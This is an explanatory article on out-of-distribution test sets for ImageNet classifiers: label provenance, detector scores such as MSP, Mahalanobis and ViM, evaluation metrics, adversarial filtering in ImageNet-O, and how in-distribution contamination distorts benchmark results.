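# Human-annotated out-of-distribution benchmarks for ImageNet, and whether images hard for people are hard for classifiers

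## How an out-of-distribution test for ImageNet works

An image classifier assigns each photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. The best-known list comes from ImageNet-1K, a dataset of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers have used for over a decade to train and compare classifiers. Many photographs show nothing on that list, but a classifier still labels them, because it divides a total probability of one among its classes and returns the class with the largest share. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog shown to a network whose only classes are "cat" and "dog".

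An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set for ImageNet is a collection of photographs that show no object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Researchers use it to measure how well a monitor rejects such photographs. A monitor is a second component that scores each input and accepts or rejects the classifier's answer. It should let through in-distribution (ID) photographs, which show an object from at least one of the classes. Telling OOD and ID photographs apart is laborious, largely because of how ImageNet got its labels.

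### Where ImageNet's labels came from

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they chose 1,000 classes and collected images for them. The classes came from the full ImageNet, which has about 14 million images filed under 21,841 entries of WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups from general to specific. No chosen class contains another. For each class, they searched for the synonyms on several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so they also added words from the parent entry ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and repeated the searches in other languages.

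Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a batch of candidate images with the definition of one class and marked the images that contained an object of that class. The instructions encouraged them to select images regardless of clutter, occlusion or the number of objects. Several workers voted on each image, and it was kept only if a convincing majority had marked it. The number of votes needed depended on the class, with images of a Burmese cat needing more than images of a cat. The 2012 edition, still the standard one, has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with a single label.

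Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. That figure doesn't measure whether another label would have fitted as well or better. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out that the search query fixed each image's label before anyone saw the image, and that the workers never learned what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who sees a small wiry dog and has to decide only whether it is one particular breed will tend to say yes.

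To see how much this mattered, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation images and collected about 14 possible labels for each, mostly from the predictions of ten networks. Annotators first judged each label on its own, as the original workers had. For nearly 40% of the images, another label got at least as many votes as the official one. New annotators then saw the surviving labels side by side and picked one for each distinct object. They chose substantially fewer labels, so part of the ambiguity had come from how the question was asked rather than from the images. But more than a fifth of the images contained objects from two or more ImageNet classes, and in 650 of those 2,156 images most annotators picked a main object that didn't match the label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and estimated that about 12%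 of the labels were incorrect.

An ImageNet label records, at best, that one object is present, but an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set requires knowing that objects from all 1,000 classes are absent. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if no object of any ImageNet-1K class appears in it, even in the background. A picture from a category called "sky" fails if it contains a plane. Class names can't rule out such objects, so people have to check the images. The presence of these objects is called in-distribution (ID) contamination, and it affected more than half of the images in some older test sets.

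### New classes and changed appearances

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for two kinds of change. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) define semantic shift as a change of classes, where the training and test data have no labels in common. An animal that belongs to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is an example. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images change, as when a whippet is photographed in fog. The distribution of images, P(x), differs from training, while the probability of a label given an image, P(y | x), does not. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on vision systems for landing aircraft, name weather, lighting and the camera's sensor as typical causes of covariate shift.

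Semantic shift has a sharper boundary than a change such as brightness. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. No point in this decline clearly marks where the images become OOD. At factor two, a monitor that rejected every image would discard mostly correct answers. Rejecting images from a new class never discards a correct answer, because none of the network's available labels is right for them.

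ImageNet OOD test sets are meant to test for semantic shift, so an image counts as OOD when it shows no object from the 1,000 classes. Yang and colleagues warn that images from a different source may also differ from ImageNet's in ways unrelated to their classes, and that a detector can exploit this covariate shift.

### Two ways of scoring an image

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to reject images of classes outside the training set. It computes a score s(x) for each image x and accepts the image as in-distribution (ID) if the score is at least a threshold τ. Otherwise, it rejects the image. Most detectors leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute the score from values the network already produces. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 such detectors into four groups by which values they use.

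The oldest and simplest works on the classifier's output. For each class c the network's last layer produces a raw value z(c), known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(z(c)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(1000))]

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score:

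MSP(x) = the largest p(c | x) over all classes c

The score is the probability that the classifier gives to its top answer. The exponential function makes this a poor measure of certainty. With three classes and logits of 3, 2 and 1, the top probability is 67%, and raising the first logit to 5 increases it to 94%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%. The score is still useful for comparing images, because familiar images tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average top probability of 72%, but a random CIFAR-10 image scored higher than a random scene 95% of the time.

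Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went one layer further back. Before it computes the logits, the network condenses the image into a list of numbers, its features h(x). From the training images they calculated the mean feature vector μ(c) of every class, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which describes how the features of a class spread around its mean. The Mahalanobis score is then

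M(x) = the largest value, over all classes c, of −(h(x) − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ(c))

The term after the minus sign is the squared distance from the image to a class mean, with deviations weighted more heavily in directions where the training images vary little. The minus sign makes smaller distances give higher scores, so the score depends on the nearest class.

Lee and colleagues preferred distance to probability for a geometric reason. When a line separates two clusters of points, softmax can give a high probability to a point very far out on one side, even though it lies near neither cluster. The distance score penalises such points. In one test, they showed photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. MSP rejected 32.5% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score rejected 54.5%. Adjusting the input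 slightly and using scores from several layers of the network raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96.4%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a harder setting, many detectors struggle to improve consistently on MSP.

### From scores to error rates

The most common measure, FPR@95, uses that 95% threshold. It is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. "Positive" here means ID, so a false positive is an OOD image that the monitor accepts.

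If a test has 1,000 ID images and 100 OOD images, the threshold is the 950th-highest ID score. The monitor then accepts 950 ID images and wrongly rejects 50. If 17 of the OOD images also reach the threshold, FPR@95 is 17%, and a lower value is better. The threshold can be quite lax. For the two ImageNet networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues compared in an illustration, accepting 95% of ID images meant accepting any image with a top probability of 38% or more.

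The other usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random OOD image, so a detector that guesses at random gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. For example, if two ID images score 0.9 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.2, the ID image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 75%.

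The same detector can look quite different under AUROC and FPR@95. In the example with 17 accepted images, AUROC could be between about 79% and 99%, depending on where the scores fall on either side of the threshold. It would be near 99% if the 17 images only just reached the threshold and the other 83 scored below every ID image. A small group of hard OOD images may therefore barely lower AUROC, even though it accounts for all of FPR@95.

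### Hard for people, for the classifier or for the monitor

It is tempting to call an OOD image "hard" and leave it there, but the word covers several things.

Human difficulty is how often, or for how long, people struggle with an image. It depends on whether the task is to name the object or to decide whether it belongs to any of the 1,000 classes. Guérin and colleagues mention a dinosaur as a clear case of an OOD image for CIFAR-10, and people can agree without knowing the species. Conversely, someone who recognises a northern elephant seal at once may still have to find out that ImageNet-1K has a class for sea lions, and that sea lions, unlike elephant seals, have external ears.

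Deciding whether an image is in-distribution also requires remembering the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Tsipras and colleagues considered it infeasible for untrained annotators to choose among all of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected their images themselves and, as a reminder, displayed the five classes that a network ranked highest for each image. Such suggestions may influence the person's decision, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge of their own relabelling. Rozumnyi and colleagues let their annotators label an image "ambiguous", rather than ID or OOD, when the available evidence could not settle the question.

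The classifier difficulty of an ID image is how often networks mislabel it. None of the 1,000 classes is correct for an OOD image, so by this definition every OOD image has an error rate of 100%. Only the network's confidence in the wrong class can vary. Monitor difficulty is how often monitors accept an image that they should reject.

When MSP is the monitor, these two difficulties are the same, because the monitor's score is the classifier's confidence. They can differ when the score is based on features. For example, an OOD image may lie far from every class mean but still get a top probability of 90%. The classifier is then confidently wrong, but a monitor that uses the Mahalanobis score can still reject the image. Another OOD image may lie close to the means of two similar classes, so that the classifier splits its probability between them. MSP is then low, but the Mahalanobis score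 is high.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) concludes that the Mahalanobis score does not depend on the classifier's confidence. Its evidence is that a version of the score without separate class distributions detected OOD images as well as the original did. The score also has weaknesses. According to *Mahalanobis++* (2025), it can correlate strongly with the length of the feature vector, and it then misses OOD images with short vectors unless all vectors are first rescaled to the same length. An image that is hard for one monitor may therefore be easy for another, even when both use the same classifier.

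Guérin and colleagues objected to a test set that kept only images that two annotators had independently labelled OOD. They argued that images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network, and that even a set that is difficult for the classifier might be too easy for the monitor.

In the worked example, suppose people inspect the 100 OOD images and discard ten of the 17 that the monitor accepted, because each of the ten has an ImageNet object in the background. The monitor now accepts seven of the remaining 90, so FPR@95 drops from 17% to 7.8%. The lower figure is fairer, since accepting those ten was not a mistake. FPR@95 would drop by the same amount if people discarded those ten because they could not tell whether the images were ID or OOD. But then some of the discarded images may really have been OOD, and a monitor in use would keep accepting images like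 them. We therefore cannot tell from FPR@95 alone whether human judgments have made the test cleaner, easier or both.

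## ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a network misjudged them

Researchers used to test ImageNet monitors on images borrowed from other datasets, such as close-ups of textures and pictures of scenes, or on synthetic blobs. Some of these look so unlike ImageNet that a monitor could reject them from simple pixel statistics. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-O, which they designed to be a harder test. They believed it was the first out-of-distribution (OOD) test set made for ImageNet classifiers. Its images resemble ImageNet's but show things outside ImageNet's classes. For example, ImageNet has a class for triceratops but none for Tyrannosaurus, so a Tyrannosaurus makes a good test image.

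### How a ResNet-50 selected the images

Hendrycks and colleagues started from the full ImageNet, also known as ImageNet-22K, and removed the ImageNet-1K images. The remaining images came from the same collection process as ImageNet-1K, so in principle only the classes differed. They picked 200 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes to count as known, including triceratops, accordion and cucumber.

They then ran a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the remaining images and kept those that it assigned to a known class with high confidence. These are the images that a monitor using maximum softmax probability (MSP) would wrongly accept. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then selected the visually clear images by hand. The finished set has 2,000 images, an average of ten for each known class.

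Adversarial filtering means building a test set from images that a chosen network gets wrong. For ImageNet-O, the students also preferred images that a person can interpret easily, so the dataset is meant to be easy for people and hard for the network. However, the evidence that it is easy for people is mostly the students' own selection.

### The scores, then and later

Hendrycks and colleagues reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of rejected images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the monitor rejects. Their test combined the 2,000 OOD images with the 10,000 validation images of the 200 known classes. One image in six was OOD, so a monitor that guesses at random gets an AUPR of about 16.7%.

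With MSP as the monitor, a ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and a DenseNet-121 scored 16.1%, slightly worse than guessing. This ResNet-50 was a new copy trained from scratch, so the images were also hard for networks that had not been used to choose them. Bigger or newer designs did somewhat better, with a ResNet-152 reaching 18.0% and the best network tested, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, reaching 24.8%.

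Other early results were also poor. Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, tried several detectors and did best with ODIN, which flattens the softmax probabilities and slightly alters the image before scoring it. Its highest AUROC was 82.2%, with a ResNet-152. They treated OOD images as the positives, so their false positive rate is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly rejects. At best, this rate was 76.9% when the detector caught 95% of ImageNet-O. These figures probably overstate ODIN's performance, because they tuned its settings using OOD images.

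ImageNet-O has since become much easier for classifiers. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, wrongly accepts only 18.0% of ImageNet-O images (its FPR@95) with the best of 21 detectors. Part of that progress may not be real, because EVA02-L trained on the labels of the full ImageNet, the source of ImageNet-O's images, before its final training on ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that such training would make the test trivial. In their own trial it raised a ResNet-50's score only from 16.2% to 21.9%, so the warning was too strong for that network, though a larger one may benefit more.

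### What adversarial filtering guarantees

Adversarial filtering guarantees that the network and monitor used to select the images do badly together on the finished set, so their low score reflects the selection and isn't a new finding about the network. The same network with a feature-based monitor, or a later network, won't necessarily do badly, although the DenseNet-121 result shows that some of the difficulty can carry over to another network.

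The filter also doesn't guarantee that an image is OOD. When a network is confident about a supposedly OOD image, it may be wrong, or it may have correctly recognised an object from a known class even though the image has a different label. For example, the full ImageNet has a separate entry for analytical balances, so deleting the images of ImageNet-1K leaves them in. But ImageNet-1K has a class for scales and weighing machines, which was one of the 200 known classes. A network that confidently classifies an analytical balance as a scale is right, but the filter counts this as a mistake and keeps the image.

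Keeping only the images that a network classifies with high confidence can increase the share that aren't OOD. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidate images (2%) contain a known object that nobody has noticed. If the network is confident about half of those 200 because it detects the object, and about 5% of the other 9,800 by mistake, the filter keeps 100 + 490 = 590 images. The share that aren't OOD rises from 2% to 17% (100 of 590).

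The students' check was supposed to remove these images, but it must have missed some. Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled images from ImageNet-O and found ImageNet objects in 20.2% of those where they could decide whether one was present.

### A separate test for every model

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, objected that ImageNet-O measures only one level of difficulty and defines it by one network's mistakes. They ran 525 ImageNet classifiers on it, and every other model beat the ResNet-50, many by a wide margin. They proposed building a separate test for each model instead of searching for images that are hard in general.

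They first removed the ImageNet-1K classes from the full ImageNet's list, along with more general and more specific versions of them. For example, they removed "bear" because ImageNet-1K has "brown bear". They also removed duplicates and classes whose objects usually appear together with those of an ImageNet-1K class, such as pool tables and pool balls. They took 200 images from each remaining class, 150 to estimate the class's difficulty and 50 for the test.

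The severity of a class y for a given model is the model's average confidence on the 150 estimation images:

s(y) = [confidence(x₁) + … + confidence(x₁₅₀)] / 150

A high value means that the model tends to mistake the class for one it was trained on. Galil and colleagues sorted the classes by severity and slid a window of 1,000 classes along the list, one class at a time. They picked the windows at every tenth percentile from 0 to 100, which gives eleven severity levels. Level 5 is the middle window, and level 10 holds the 1,000 classes on which the model is most confident. The model's score at each level is its AUROC on the test images of those classes. Because each model has its own sorted list, level 5 can be much harder for one model than for another.

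Across the 525 models, detection got worse with every level and was near chance at level 10. Most OOD classes appeared at every level for at least one model, so whether a class is hard depends largely on the model. One exception is the viceroy butterfly, which looks very much like the monarch, an ImageNet-1K class. Every model labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Most people would too, unless they knew to look for a black line across the hindwing. Galil and colleagues kept such lookalikes by default because an expert can tell them apart, but let users exclude them.

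Suppose two models face four OOD classes, and each level contains two classes instead of 1,000. (Verdigris is the green coating on weathered copper.)

| OOD class | Model A: mean confidence | Model A: AUROC | Model B: mean confidence | Model B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrannosaurus | 0.80 | 60% | 0.50 | 85% |
| Cue ball | 0.70 | 70% | 0.65 | 75% |
| Elephant seal | 0.40 | 90% | 0.75 | 65% |
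| Verdigris | 0.30 | 95% | 0.60 | 80% |

Model A has a higher average AUROC than model B over all four classes, 79% to 76%, but a lower one at the hardest level, 65% to 70%. Model A's hardest level consists of the Tyrannosaurus and the cue ball, while model B's consists of the elephant seal and the cue ball. On model B's two hardest classes, model A averages 80%, compared with model B's 70%.

Galil and colleagues defend comparisons at level 10 with a short proof. If model B scores higher on its own worst classes than model A does on its own, then model B must also score higher than model A on model A's worst classes, because model B does at least as well on those as on its own worst classes. That holds in the example, where model B scores 80% on Tyrannosaurus and cue ball and model A scores 65%. The proof doesn't show which model scores higher on other classes.

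It also assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence have the lowest AUROC, which needn't be true. Suppose every ID image scores 0.8. An OOD class whose images all score 0.75 has an AUROC of 100%, because the monitor separates it perfectly. Another class, with half its images at 0.9 and half at 0.3, has a lower mean of 0.6 but an AUROC of only 50%.

With tailored tests, then, a gap between two models may come from the models or from the images, whereas in use both models would see the same photographs. The ranking of models also depends on the level. Galil and colleagues concluded that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a model, and rankings at neighbouring levels are indeed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between levels 0 and 1. But the correlation between levels 0 and 10 is only 0.38.

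Tailoring doesn't solve the labelling problem either. Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled images from this benchmark and found ImageNet objects in 38.2% of those they could label conclusively. Any model that recognises oranges will assign high confidence to images in a class like "orange tree", which often show oranges. Sorting by confidence should push such classes towards the top levels, so some of the near-chance performance at level 10 may come from models correctly recognising ImageNet objects.

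### Whether failures collect wrong labels

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this side effect of selection using ID images, whose labels people had already checked. ImageNet's validation images have two human relabellings, one by Volkov and colleagues and an older one called ReaL. Guo counted a label as wrong if Volkov's annotators had found no object of that class in the image, which was true of 11.1% of the images. Guo then selected images as a benchmark builder would, by running some classifiers and keeping the images they got wrong, and counted the wrong labels among the images kept.

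Keeping only the images that one ResNet-50 failed on left about a quarter of them, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Keeping only the images that all 66 of the classifiers trained with ImageNet labels failed on left 1,892, and 61% of those with a settled annotation had a wrong label (69% according to ReaL). Only 11% were what a benchmark builder wants, a correctly labelled picture of a single object in which no model names a class that is present.

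Guo describes the effect with one equation:

θ = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels at the start, f is the share of all images that survive, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. Selection raises the share of wrong labels whenever c is larger than f. With the single ResNet-50, about 59% of the wrongly labelled images survived but only 19% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time stricter selection halved the number of survivors, θ rose by a factor of about 1.4.

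Published test sets are also cleaned by hand, so Guo audited two, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard. ImageNet-A is the ID companion of ImageNet-O. To build it, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from the web, removed every image that either of two ResNet-50s classified correctly in any of ten crops, and again selected clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network filtering, and 80 are in the final set of 7,500 images. ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images from several ImageNet-style datasets. Its builders kept images that CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops.

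One volunteer labelled 450 items for the audit: 200 images from ImageNet-A, 200 from the part of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from ImageNet, 20 repeats of earlier items, and 30 controls on which both relabellings agreed. The volunteer saw each image with the names and definitions of its accepted classes, but no model output, and answered "correct", "wrong" or "unclear". Guo could use the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues directly for the half of ImageNet-Hard that does come from ImageNet.

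On the controls, the volunteer never called a correct label wrong but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels they gave a verdict on. Guo therefore also gives estimates corrected for missed errors.

| Images | Who judged the labels | Wrong labels | Corrected for missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | The volunteer | 10% | 14% |
| ImageNet-Hard, from ImageNet | Volkov and colleagues' annotators | 32% | no correction |
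| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | The volunteer | 41% | 57% |
| ImageNet-Hard, whole set | Both, weighted by size | 36% | 44% |

The difference between the two test sets is large, but the figures for single rows are uncertain. The volunteer answered "unclear" for 28% of all items, including 60 of the 200 images from ImageNet-A. Depending on how those 60 are counted, the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A could be from 7% to 37%. Guo finds no measurable increase in label errors there, since ImageNet-A's 10% rate is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%. For the same 200 classes, however, ImageNet's rate is 6.5%, and the interval around the 10% runs from 5% to 16%, so the data are consistent with both no increase and a doubling. Some of the labels marked wrong in ImageNet-Hard may also belong to objects that are present but unrecognisable in the photograph.

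Using AI models to check labels didn't work for ImageNet-A. The volunteer had called 14 of its labels wrong, and two vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, jointly flagged only one of them.

Two things may explain ImageNet-A's lower rate of wrong labels. The first is its restriction to 200 classes. When Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's selection rule to the validation images, 24% of the selected images had wrong labels, far below the 60% that the trend from the other experiments predicted. A network limited to 200 classes can't mistake an image for one of the other 800, which removes many failures on correctly and wrongly labelled images alike. The rule therefore selects fewer images without getting better at picking out label errors. The second explanation is that students also selected ImageNet-A's images by hand, a step Guo's version left out. This could explain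 the further drop from 24% to 10%, although the two sets of images come from different sources.

### What carries over to OOD test sets

Guo's equation needs only the rates at which good and bad images survive selection, so it also works for OOD test sets, where a wrong label means that a known object is present. The percentages don't carry over from ID test sets, because a wrongly labelled ID image survives unless the classifier predicts the same wrong label. A contaminated OOD image survives only if the network is confident about it, and the network may miss a small object in the background.

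This suggests that stronger networks make riskier filters for OOD images, since they should recognise more of the hidden objects and misjudge fewer of the real OOD images. Guo found a similar pattern for ID images. Wrong labels accounted for 18% of the mistakes made by AlexNet, a 2012 network, and 42% of those made by the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. No one has yet run the equivalent experiment on an OOD set.

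ImageNet-O's contamination rate alone can't show whether selecting images with a ResNet-50 increased contamination. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a higher rate, 32.1%, in a test set that took its classes at random from the full ImageNet, without adversarial filtering. But the students may have removed more contaminated images from ImageNet-O than the ResNet-50's selection added. Separating the two effects would require inspecting the images the ResNet-50 selected, before the students filtered them.

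Guo did try checking the ID images that survived selection. These were 5,735 validation images, each misclassified by at least 50 of the 66 classifiers, and 36 other models averaged 22% accuracy on them. Guo then kept only the images that both relabellings confirmed as showing the labelled class and nothing else from ImageNet. Accuracy rose to 44%, still far below the 79% that these models reach on the whole validation set. But only 444 images passed, although Volkov and colleagues' annotators judged the labels of more than 3,000 to be correct. The other correctly labelled images were dropped because they showed several known objects or because the two relabellings disagreed. A hand-checked OOD set can lose hard but valid images in much the same way.

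## OpenImage-O and NINCO, test sets checked by people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) built OpenImage-O, the test set in *ViM*, from ordinary photographs and had people look at every one. For ImageNet-O, students made the final selection from images that a network had already misjudged. OpenImage-O has 17,632 images, almost nine times as many as ImageNet-O.

### Ten classes at a time

The photographs in OpenImage-O come from the test set of OpenImages, a public dataset. That test set has 125,436 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They were collected without a list of class names or tags, so the mix of subjects is roughly what people happen to photograph.

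Wang and colleagues had an ImageNet classifier pick the ten most likely classes for each photograph so that labellers didn't have to consider all 1,000. Labellers saw the photograph next to the names of those ten classes and, for each class, the example whose features were most similar to the photograph's. They answered "yes", "no" or "difficult" when asked whether the photograph belonged to any of the ten. At least two people labelled each photograph independently, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if they agreed that it was out-of-distribution (OOD). Wang and colleagues also spot-checked the result.

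About one photograph in seven was kept. The others showed or seemed to show an ImageNet object, or left at least one labeller unsure. An unclear image could therefore be removed either because a labeller answered "difficult" or because the labellers disagreed.

A weakness of the shortcut is that the labellers never had to consider the other 990 classes. If a photograph shows a small ImageNet object that the classifier missed, the object's class may not be among the ten, and a labeller can truthfully answer "no" even though the photograph is in-distribution (ID). A second labeller won't catch this mistake, because both see the same ten classes.

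### Why the range of subjects matters

Wang and colleagues used OpenImage-O to test a detector of their own, virtual-logit matching (ViM). It combines the classifier's output with its features. From 200,000 training images, they work out the directions in which the features mostly vary. The part of an image's feature vector outside those directions is called its residual, and a long residual means that the image has features unlike those of the training images. ViM turns the residual into a logit for an imaginary extra class:

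v(x) = α × (length of the residual of x)

ViM(x) = exp(v(x)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(1000)) + exp(v(x))]

The constant α scales the residuals so that the average v(x) over the training images equals the average top logit. ViM(x) is the probability of the imaginary class, so a high value means the image is probably OOD. If three classes have logits of 5, 2 and 1, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 94% regardless of the residual. ViM is 11% if v(x) is 3 and 72% if v(x) is 6, so a monitor that uses ViM can reject an image even when the classifier is confident about it.

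Wang and colleagues compared nine detectors on four test sets, using BiT, a ResNet variant trained only on ImageNet-1K. The test sets were OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O, close-ups of textures, and photographs of 110 plant species from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. The table gives AUROC for three of the nine detectors.

| Test set | MSP | Residual alone | ViM | Best of nine minus their average |
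|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.2% | 80.6% | 91.5% | 5.6 points |
| iNaturalist plants | 87.9% | 76.8% | 89.3% | 6.1 points |
| Textures | 79.8% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 10.5 points |
| ImageNet-O | 57.1% | 81.6% | 83.9% | 14.4 points |

The residual alone is far better than MSP on textures and far worse on plants. It is also much better on ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because the ResNet-50 gave them high softmax probabilities. The residual doesn't use those probabilities, so it avoids much of the difficulty that the selection created.

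Wang and colleagues use the last column to measure how easily a detector can "hack" a test set by exploiting something its images have in common. OpenImage-O is the hardest to hack by this measure. The column depends on one network and the nine detectors they picked, and a large gap may also mean that one detector is better. Still, the table shows that a test set with a single kind of image can reverse the ranking of two detectors.

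OpenImage-O isn't easy, either. With BiT, MSP accepted 73.7% of OpenImage-O images as in-distribution at the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images (FPR@95), and ViM accepted 44.0%. With a vision transformer pretrained on the full ImageNet, MSP accepted 34.2% and ViM accepted 12.6%.

### How many test images were really OOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of eleven test sets, including OpenImage-O. They left out the images they couldn't decide on, at most 6.7% of any sample, and counted how many of the rest showed an ImageNet object.

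| Test set | What it contains | Images with an ImageNet object | FPR@95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi from iNaturalist | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| SSB-easy | 1,000 classes chosen by distance in WordNet | 53.4% | 50.7% |
| SSB-hard | Another 1,000 classes, chosen the same way | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| Galil and colleagues' benchmark | Classes from the full ImageNet | 38.2% | 36.3% |
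| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random classes from the full ImageNet | 32.1% | 30.5% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 360 classes from the 2010 ImageNet competition | 26.9% | 25.6% |
| Textures | Close-ups of 47 patterns | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet-O | Images that a ResNet-50 misjudged | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Flickr photographs checked by two people | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% | 2.4% |

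The last column follows from the definition of FPR@95. At the usual threshold, a perfect detector rejects every OOD image and accepts 95% of the ID images. If 57% of the Species images are ID, it accepts 0.95 × 57%, or about 54%, of the whole set. Those acceptances are correct but count as errors, so a perfect detector gets an FPR@95 of about 54%.

With samples of this size, the margin of error is about five percentage points for Species and two for OpenImage-O. The omitted images have little effect on the results. In Places, where they were most common, the share of ID images would be about 56% if all the omitted images were OOD and 62% if they were all ID.

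Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the class itself belongs in ImageNet-1K. Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has one called "hay". Most of the fungi in Species are mushrooms, and "mushroom" is also an ImageNet class. In incidental contamination, the class is outside ImageNet-1K, but the photograph also shows something from an ImageNet class. A picture of a table knife often includes a plate, and a picture of a striped texture may show a zebra.

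Better class lists can remove only categorical contamination. After Wang and colleagues dropped four patterns from Textures that matched ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed", 20.0% of the remaining images still showed an ImageNet object. Names also don't reliably reveal the categorical cases. WordNet, the database that supplied ImageNet's classes, doesn't list "police dog" as a broader or narrower term for any other breed, so a program that compares entries finds no overlap. But most of the "police dog" pictures show German shepherds, an ImageNet class.

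The two cleanest sets are OpenImage-O and the plant set. OpenImage-O covers a wide range of subjects, and it is clean because people checked each photograph. The plant set is clean because its species come from a carefully chosen list and a close-up of a flower leaves little room for other objects. But it is narrow, and Wang and colleagues' transformer accepted only 2.1% of its images with the Mahalanobis score, so it is now too easy for comparing good detectors.

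### How contamination marks down the better network

A network that recognises objects better finds more of the hidden ones, so the test counts more errors against it. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat that isn't in ImageNet-1K, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer correctly recognised the oranges and was confident enough for MSP to accept the image, which the test counts as a false positive. A ResNet-50 misclassified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that MSP rejected the image, which the test counts as correct.

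This can reverse a ranking. Let p be the share of a test set that is really ID, a the share of those images that a detector accepts, and f the share of the real OOD images that it accepts. The measured rate is then

m = p × a + (1 − p) × f

Suppose p is 57%. A weak detector that misses many of the hidden objects accepts 60% of the ID images and 30% of the OOD images, so its measured rate is 34.2 + 12.9 = 47.1%. A strong detector accepts 95% of the ID images and 10% of the OOD images, so its measured rate is 54.2 + 4.3 = 58.5%. The weak detector gets the better score because its rate is lower, although it wrongly accepts three times as many OOD images.

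Rearranging the equation gives the effect of cleaning:

m − f = p × (a − f)

Removing ID images from an OOD test set improves a detector's score more when the detector has a wider gap between its acceptance rates for ID and OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues observed this with a vision transformer. Cleaning Species lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score, while cleaning Places lowered it by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed false positives in Species contained ImageNet objects.

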